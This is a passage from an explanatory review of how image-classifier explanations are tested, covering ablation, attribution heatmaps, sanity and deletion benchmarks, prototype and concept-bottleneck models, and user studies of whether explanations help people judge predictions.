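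This problem may be less severe in the early layers of a convolutional network, where receptive fields are small, than in a transformer, which can combine information from distant patches in a single layer. Han and colleagues showed what drives their features but, unlike Sharma, did not test whether those features affect a classification.

### What ablation can get wrong

The network may still use windows or landing gear, even though Sharma found that switching off any single feature never changed a prediction. Several of the 8,192 features may detect cabin windows, and the others can make up for the one he switched off. In the zebra example, each of the two stripe units made the other look less important in the same way. Switching off groups of related features, as Sharma suggests, would test this directly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that effects add up across units. Removing the five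 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

Ablation can also exaggerate a feature's importance, because it puts the network into a state that no photograph would produce. Suppose we switch off a snow unit while the units for ski slopes and chairlifts stay active. The later layers have never received this combination, so they may respond badly even if they normally rely little on snow. This may also be why Morcos and colleagues did more damage by fixing units at their average activation than by setting them to zero, since many rectified units are often at zero anyway.

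Autoencoders never rebuild a layer's activations perfectly, which also complicates ablation tests. If a researcher switches off a feature and passes the rebuilt activations on, part of any change in the network's output comes from errors in the rebuilding. Sharma therefore first ran the network on rebuilt activations with every feature left on, then measured the effect of each ablation against that baseline.

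Altering the image avoids unnatural combinations of activations only if the altered image looks natural, and a blurred cockpit or a cat with elephant skin is unlike anything in the training set. A photograph of the same ski resort in summer would be a fairer test of whether the network relies on snow, although the light, the trees and the people's clothes would also change.

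## Do heatmaps show which parts of an image decided the class?

Covering part of a photograph can show whether that part affected the label, but someone has to choose what to cover. An attribution map scores every part at once, and researchers usually lay it over the photograph as a heatmap. If the map for "zebra" is brightest over the stripes, people tend to conclude that the stripes decided the label. Whether that conclusion is right depends on how the method computes the scores, and different methods often produce different maps for the same photograph.

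### Three ways to compute a map

The **input gradient** is the simplest. For a class score S, the value at pixel i is

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a score S rises with the strength of the stripes, x, until x reaches 1, and then stays flat, so that S = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although removing the stripes would lower the score from 1 to 0.

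**Integrated gradients** deal with this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, to the photograph:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the whole difference the stripes make. The values for all pixels add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness. But a pixel that is as dark as the baseline always gets 0, even if it belongs to one of the zebra's black stripes.

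**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. Each feature map Aᵏ gets one weight, and the heatmap G is the rectified sum:

wₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions

G = max(w₁A¹ + w₂A² + …, 0)

Suppose the last layer has two 2×2 feature maps, and the class score is 2 times the average of the first minus the average of the second. Each value has a weight of one quarter in its map's average, so the gradient of the score is 0.5 everywhere in the first map and −0.25 everywhere in the second.

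| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A¹ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5A¹ − 0.25A² | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Heatmap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM then enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, so the top left quarter lights up.

Averaging the gradients can highlight the wrong place if later layers treat positions differently, as VGG's do. If the gradients in the first map were 0, 1, 1 and 0, their average would still be 0.5 and the heatmap would be the same, but a small change at the top left of that map would no longer affect the score. Enlarging the grid also relies on each position describing the part of the photograph beneath it. This is only roughly true, because the receptive fields in the last layers of a ResNet-50 can be wider than the photograph.

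### Randomising the network

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change if someone replaces the learned weights with random numbers. If it stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) warn in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a heatmap's appearance can mislead. Several popular kinds of heatmap look much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using any network.

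"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, and of small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. One test randomised the layers from the top down until all were random, and another randomised one layer at a time. The paper also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

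Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients were harder to judge. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, probably because the formula multiplies by the pixel values. But the signs were scrambled, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included, while it stayed much higher when only absolute values were compared.

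The choice of similarity measure affects other results too. On ImageNet, the structural similarity index rated Grad-CAM about as unchanged as the two methods that failed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with this index, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and c is a small constant. If a method outputs noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.05 and c = 0.0009, the factor is then 0.009, so the maps count as almost completely different. A method that produced noise without using the network would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Input gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which may be one reason they score well.

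Binder and colleagues also argue that a good heatmap should sometimes stay partly the same when some of the network's weights are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random weights above them can't make the lake affect the class scores. In a ResNet, part of the signal bypasses each block of layers, and the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones after one layer was randomised. They accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check on whether a heatmap depends on the weights, but not as a way to rank methods.

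The result can also depend on the task. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, even a random network's heatmap may highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for a random ResNet-18 but only the espresso for the trained one, so the method passed the check. The evidence is example maps without an overall score, but it shows that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

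### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the class score falls. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. If the map is right, the score should rise quickly. If the score barely falls when the top-ranked pixels are deleted, the network doesn't need them to score the class highly. The map may be wrong, or other pixels may carry the same information.

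Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the networks ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the input gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result in the randomisation test.

A rapid fall can mislead, though, because deletion creates images unlike any the network has trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information was still there, and the original network failed mainly because the images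 were unfamiliar.

The choice of replacement colour also affects the result. If deleted pixels turn black, deleting a black cat barely changes the image, while deleting the white wall behind it changes the image a lot. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on this choice.

Even without these problems, deletion and insertion can score the same map differently. Suppose a zebra has stripes on its neck and flank, and either patch is enough for the label. A map that highlights only the neck does well if we keep only the highlighted pixels, because the label survives, but badly if we delete them, because the flank remains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists these among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Another measure checks whether the values in a map add up to the change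 in the score, which integrated gradients pass by design, whether or not the map is useful.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, to deal with unfamiliar images:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

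A better map should produce a larger drop in accuracy. The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the class. A ranking that put all the useless inputs first looked good without retraining, because accuracy still fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to disappear, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

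They then tested 18 versions of attribution methods on ImageNet, bird photographs and food photographs, training five ResNet-50 networks for each setting. Removing the pixels chosen by the input gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. An edge filter that did not use the network did at least as well as these methods. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random selection.

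A bad ROAR score shows that the remaining pixels still identify the class, but not that the original network ignored the removed pixels. If the original network recognised zebras by their stripes and the map correctly highlighted them, a new network trained without the stripes could still learn to use the ears and mane. The score therefore depends on how much information the photographs repeat as well as on how good the map is. Hooker and colleagues remove pixels at several levels partly for this reason, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of some information is gone.

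The shape of the removed area also has a large effect. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained a ResNet-50:

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neither choice uses the network, but the rectangle scores far better as an explanation under ROAR. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a new network can probably fill in scattered gaps more easily than one large hole. Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later version meant to stop networks from guessing the class from the shape of the removed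 area.

This bias could explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues noticed. It could also have helped Grad-CAM, which they did not test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found Grad-CAM among the best methods in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, but Grad-CAM's maps are always smooth because they are enlarged from a small grid.

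### Overlap with the object

Localisation tests compare a heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. In the pointing game, the heatmap scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the outline. Other tests measure what share of the heatmap's total value falls inside the outline.

When a heatmap misses the object, the map may be wrong, or the network may have used the background. Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors suggested that a network recognised dumbbells partly by the arms holding them. A correct heatmap might then point at an arm and count as a miss, while a map that always pointed at the dumbbell would count as a hit. The test favours maps that match what people expect the network to use, which is a problem for anyone looking for unexpected cues. A method that always pointed to the middle of the photograph could also score well without using any information from the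 network, because the main object is often there.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared attribution methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images. Grad-CAM came first in five of the six localisation comparisons. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM finds the labelled areas, but weaker evidence that the classifier relied on them.

### Images with a known answer

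For ordinary photographs, nobody knows the correct heatmap. As *XAI-Units* (2025) points out, most scores can therefore only compare methods with one another, not show whether any of them is good. The alternative is to build images for which the correct heatmap is at least roughly known, as Yona and Greenfeld did with the espresso and the baboon.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) did this with 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The program can draw the same bird without its beak, and the training set includes birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not create an unfamiliar image.

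Hesse and colleagues measure how much each part matters by removing it and recording how far the class score falls. They then add up the heatmap's values inside each part and compare the two rankings. Suppose removing the beak lowers the score most, followed by the wings, tail, feet and eyes, and the heatmap gives the same order except that it puts the wings ahead of the beak. The rank correlation is 0.9, which they rescale to (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. On this scale, 0.5 means the rankings are uncorrelated.

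Another test uses heatmaps for two species other than the bird's own, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird. Each map should highlight the parts that its species shares with the bird. A method that fails this test may show what stands out in the image rather than what counts toward a particular class.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of methods and networks, including VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Of the methods that work with any network, integrated gradients did best on average. Grad-CAM often missed relevant parts, perhaps because its grid is coarse and the parts are small. The order of the methods changed from one network to another. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance, even when they found the right areas.

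BagNet got the best overall score. It evaluates small patches of the image separately and combines the results with a linear classifier. A heatmap suits it well because, unlike most networks, it works patch by patch.

A bad result on FunnyBirds is easier to interpret than a bad deletion or ROAR result, because the network being tested is the same one that produced the heatmap and was trained on incomplete birds. But removing one part at a time can underestimate the importance of two parts when either is enough to identify the class. The pictures are also much simpler than photographs, so a method that does well on them could still fail on ImageNet.

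### Do the tests agree?

The main results for four common methods conflict:

| Method | Random weights | Deletion | ROAR | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Passes | Worse than guided backpropagation | No better than random | Not reported |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on whether signs count | Worse than guided backpropagation | No better than random | Best average among general methods |
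| Guided backpropagation | Fails on ordinary tasks, passes on special ones | Better than both methods above | No better than random | Not reported |
| Grad-CAM | Passes, but changes little by one measure | Not in Binder and colleagues' comparison | Among the best on CIFAR-10 | Often misses parts |

Newer work has not settled the matter. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* scored methods on faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity and randomisation. Grad-CAM led in localisation but was not the best method overall, and on one robustness measure a random map beat every real method on two of the three datasets. *NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single measure is neutral between families of methods. It tests coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's by deleting whole regions, because a 7×7 grid can't rank individual pixels.

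Some of the disagreement is reasonable because the tests measure different things. A map can depend strongly on the weights and still rank the pixels badly. Someone choosing a method should therefore look for a test close to the intended use. For example, someone checking whether a network relies on a watermark would benefit most from knowing how well the method detects watermarks that researchers deliberately added to the training photographs.

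### An impossibility result

People often read a positive value in a heatmap as a sign that more of that feature would raise the score, and a value of zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither conclusion is generally safe for a large group of methods. Their theorem has these conditions:

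- The method is complete, so its values add up to the difference between the score for the image and the average score for the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's value depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user wants to know about.
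- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary networks with rectification usually meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features, both meet the first two conditions. Under these conditions, no rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing at distinguishing two kinds of behaviour near the image. If a rule correctly detects a rising score at least 90% of the time for every model whose score rises, it gives the wrong answer at least 90% of the time for some models whose score falls.

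A one-pixel example shows why. The baseline is 0 and the pixel's value is 1. One model's score is S = x. Another model's score rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Integrated gradients assign the pixel a value of 1 in both cases, because both scores are 1 higher than at the baseline. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first model's score and lowers the second's. The input gradient reflects this difference, since it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

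The theorem covers every model in the family, including ones that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the attributions could predict which direction of change raised the score, or even whether the pixel mattered much. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, but so did the input gradient and SmoothGrad, to which the theorem does not apply.

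These experiments are a harsh test of image heatmaps, since few people use heatmaps to predict the effect of a single pixel. But the theorem also applies to groups of pixels. It does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's values need not add up to any particular total, though this does not guarantee that Grad-CAM is reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly by changing the feature many times and recording the results. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect the influence of a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. Adversarial examples suggest that an ordinary classifier's output can change much faster, so testing one would take more runs.

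### Where the network looked and what it detected there

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap wouldn't show which features the network used within the highlighted area. If the heatmap highlights a dog's face, the network may have used the eyes, the fur, the shape of the head or a faint pattern that people can't see.

*Concept relevance propagation* tries to fill this gap by making a separate heatmap for each unit. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) builds it on an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and passes it back through the network. In the simplest version, each unit j divides its share of the score, Rⱼ, among its inputs according to how much each contributed:

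Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · aᵢwᵢⱼ / (a₁w₁ⱼ + a₂w₂ⱼ + …)

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and the values that reach the pixels form the heatmap.

Concept relevance propagation adds a filter that, at a chosen layer, sets the shares of all units to zero except those under study. It then passes the remaining shares down to the pixels. Suppose the score for "dog" is 10, of which a fur unit receives 6, an eye unit 3 and the other units together 1. The ordinary heatmap covers the dog's whole head. If we keep only the eye unit's share, the new heatmap adds up to 3 and shows which parts of the photograph that share came from.

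Someone still has to name the unit correctly to interpret the result. The method can treat each unit as one concept for simplicity, but a polysemantic unit would then get a single heatmap for several unrelated things. For a disputed unit such as 4e:55, the heatmap could show that the front of a car activated it, but not whether the unit detected a car or a V shape.

The shares also come from a rule for dividing up the score, not from an experiment. If the eye unit has a share of 3, removing it would not necessarily lower the score by 3, because rectification in the later layers can change the effect. To find out whether the eyes decided the label, a researcher would still have to switch off the unit or alter the eyes in that photograph.

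## Do explanations help people judge a classifier's decisions?

The tests of heatmaps mostly check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. An explanation is useful if it helps people do something, such as notice the network's mistakes. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that a list of all the network's weights would be completely faithful but too complex for anyone to understand.

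An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the classifier. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people to accept or reject the labels that a ResNet-34 gave to photographs. One group saw heatmaps from a program that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this group judged the labels more accurately than people who saw only the label and the network's confidence. The heatmaps may have helped by drawing attention to the object, or by making people more sceptical, since this group rejected more labels than the others.

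### Comparing patches with prototypes

Heatmaps explain a decision after the network has made it. Another approach is to build a classifier that bases its decisions on parts people can interpret. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a photograph with prototypes, which are patches from its training photographs. It uses ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species.

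Ordinary convolutional layers first turn the photograph into a 7×7 grid with a list of numbers z at each position. A prototype p is a list of the same length, and its similarity to the photograph is

s = the highest value over all positions of log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the similarities:

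class score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype for that species, and the wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the score for red-bellied woodpecker.

Training has three stages:

1. The network learns its layers and prototypes together. Besides the classification error, it minimises the distance from each photograph to the nearest prototype of its own class and maximises the distance to those of other classes.
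2. It replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same class, so that people can look at it.
3. It adjusts the weights in the final sum and pushes those between a prototype and other classes toward zero.

Chen and colleagues compared six versions of ProtoPNet with the same networks without prototypes. On cropped photographs of birds, the versions with prototypes ranged from 2.9 percentage points more accurate to 3.5 points less accurate.

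#### Does the network see the same similarity?

The weighted sum of similarities is a faithful explanation because ProtoPNet uses it to compute the score. But ordinary convolutional layers produce the similarities, so a person can see which patches the network matched without knowing why it matched them.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) altered photographs by at most 8/255 of the pixel range, too little for people to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach better than its head, although the network still named the species correctly. They tried to move the match for each of the five most similar prototypes in 200 photographs. With a ResNet-34 as the base network, they succeeded for at least one prototype in 93% of them.

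JPEG compression can cause a similar problem by accident, without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. The ResNet-34 version was right on 82.1% of test photographs compressed in the same way, but on 46.1% of the uncompressed originals. It had learned to use traces of compression that people can barely see. The explanation still showed similar-looking parts of birds, with nothing to indicate that compression mattered.

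Both problems have partial remedies. Training on attacked photographs reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 27%, but accuracy fell from 79.6% to 58.8%. Compressing random training photographs from every species raised accuracy on the originals to 77.7% and made the similarities more stable.

Others have tried to make the prototypes clearer. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each prototype after training. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, show several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but differ in shape, the prototype probably represents the colour. Showing several patches would not reveal a reliance on compression, since people would not see what the patches had in common.

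### Predicting named concepts first

Prototypes leave people to work out what a match means. A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people named before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write its decision rule as

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here g predicts the concepts from the image x, and f predicts the label from those concepts alone. To grade arthritis in knee x-rays, for example, g predicts ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint.

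Suppose g grades narrowing as 1 and bone spurs as 2, and f adds the grades to predict a severity of 3. If a radiologist sees that the spur is a flaw in the image and changes its grade to 0, the prediction falls to 1. The radiologist couldn't make this correction with an ordinary classifier, because it doesn't give separate grades for narrowing and spurs.

Training g and f together usually means minimising the error in the label plus λ times the error in the concepts. On the x-rays, the resulting model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. On the task of identifying 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour, it got 19.9% of the labels wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting some of the wrong concepts, accuracy rose substantially on both tasks.

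The average error on the bird concepts was only 3.1%, but this doesn't prove that the network looks at the right part of the bird. Koh and colleagues gave all training photographs of a species the same concept labels. Every crow counted as having black wings, even if its wings were hidden, so a network could recognise a crow by its beak and infer the colour of its wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) checked this with methods such as heatmaps and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

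#### Hidden information in the scores

A concept score can also contain information unrelated to its name. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test in which a network classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "3" and "4". If each concept is scored only as yes or no and all digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 60%, because the network can do no better than chance on the other eight digits.

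But these models normally pass on probabilities, which can make accuracy much higher. Suppose a 9 gets a probability of 0.02 for "4", while a 0 gets 0.0001. Both probabilities are clearly too low for a 4, but f can use the difference between them to tell the odd digit from the even one. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a network gains beyond the best that the true concepts allow. If the digit network reached 90%, its leakage would be 30 points. Correcting its concepts could then make it less accurate, because the corrections would remove the hidden information.

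Leakage is hard to prevent without losing accuracy:

- Training g before f removes the incentive to hide information about the label. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that the scores still contained much more than the concepts, even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task. Adding unnamed concepts and removing correlations between concepts did not solve the problem either.
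- Passing on only yes-or-no answers from a separately trained g prevents leakage by definition, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains. Any error in g then reaches f without a hint of how uncertain it was.
- Restricting the paths between concepts and labels reduces leakage, according to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues for tolerating some leakage, partly because a network restricted to the named concepts can lose a lot of accuracy when the list is incomplete. Leakage may be acceptable to someone who only wants accurate labels, but it means the concepts explain only part of each decision.

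Low leakage alone does not make a model interpretable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. One of them, ECBM, had almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Telling right labels from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use explanations to recognise wrong predictions. Its 19 online studies, with 50 people each, covered two kinds of heatmap (Grad-CAM and BagNet) and two prototype networks (ProtoPNet and ProtoTree). ProtoTree uses a decision tree and checks at each branch whether a prototype is present.

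In the agreement task, people saw the explanation for one prediction and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class, with 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for birds:

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked, network right | Correct class picked, network wrong |
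|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

People believed most predictions, right or wrong. With Grad-CAM, they could often identify the correct class when the network had predicted it, but they did no better than guessing when the network was wrong, which is when users most need help.

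People's ratings of how similar two patches looked correlated only weakly with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and not significantly with ProtoPNet's. This evidence from ordinary photographs supports Hoffmann and colleagues' objection. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked for overly fine ratings and hid the similarity scores that ProtoPNet uses. Kim and colleagues had simplified the prototype explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in trials, so the results may not apply to someone trained to read the full ones.

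Nguyen and colleagues gave 320 lay participants the class name and a short definition, so they could also use what they already knew. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the best automatic rule for accepting or rejecting labels based on the network's confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%.

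On photographs of 120 dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule, which scored 81.1%. Most people can recognize a kettle, but few can tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter, and a heatmap over the dog's body doesn't show them the difference. People who saw the three most similar training photographs of the predicted breed instead of heatmaps scored 82.9%.

People also judged the network's decisions more accurately with similar photographs than with heatmaps on a mix of ordinary and attacked ImageNet photographs (76.1% against 72.6% for Grad-CAM). If the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, pictures of real lorikeets make the mistake easy to see, while a heatmap just highlights the bird. But on attacked photographs of dogs, both kinds of explanation tended to make people accept wrong labels, and the confidence score alone worked best. The similar photographs often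 showed a breed almost identical to the dog's real breed.

In a small study, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with similar photographs (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%). These photographs help people check whether a label is right, which doesn't require knowing why the network assigned it.

### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin and colleagues tested understanding more directly, with 1,150 online participants. People studied five images with the network's labels and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's labels for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice with new images. Hiding the heatmaps during the test matters because a heatmap that gave away the label would otherwise get a perfect score.

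The usefulness score compares the accuracy of people who trained with heatmaps to that of people who trained without them. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. One group saw maps made without the classifier, which showed what stands out in the image.

| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not from the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
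| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the wolf and husky task, the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM raised people's average accuracy from about 62% to 82%, since a heatmap highlighting the snow almost fully explains the network's decision. In the leaf task, people had to learn which veins or edges distinguished two plant families. The input gradient, one of the least useful heatmaps in the wolf and husky task, was among the most useful here, perhaps because it shows finer detail than Grad-CAM.

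No heatmap helped significantly with kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that people needed to know what the network detected, not just where. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike.

Heatmaps that scored better in a deletion test were not generally more useful to people, and may even have been slightly less useful. This is a reason not to choose a heatmap for human use by its deletion score alone. Faithfulness could still matter, because deletion is a flawed measure of it and people may have found the more faithful maps too hard to read.

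### Noticing an unexpected cue

The wolf and husky result suggests that heatmaps can reveal when a network relies on the wrong thing. But the snow was visible, and people had many chances to compare it with the labels. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested a harder case, in which people don't know what to look for.

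The researchers trained networks on images with one of three planted cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Each cue appeared only with one class. They then added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of these images to the cue's class.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw TCAV scores for named concepts, and some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. In half of the conditions, people received a warning about possible cues.

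Without a warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that a network relied on a planted cue. With a warning, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues. This makes sense, because people would use TCAV to test for a cue such as stripes only if they already suspected it.

A related problem is that heatmaps can highlight a hospital tag only in an image that contains one, so someone who checks images without tags may see nothing unusual. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps by computer and also found false alarms, in which a heatmap highlighted a cue that the network did not use.

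More optimistically, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations contain enough information to detect unknown cues. Its evidence is a computed score that compares explanations from networks with and without the cue. Someone inspecting a single network has no clean version to compare it with, so they could miss the information even if it is present.

### Why confidence is a poor measure

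Feeling more confident after seeing an explanation doesn't mean that people can judge the prediction better, because an explanation could make every prediction more convincing, including the wrong ones. In HIVE's agreement task with Grad-CAM on birds, people's average confidence was 2.9 when the prediction was right and 2.8 when it was wrong.

People also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. HIVE's participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but lowered it to 3.5 after seeing their scores. Even so, on average, they would choose a network without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones.

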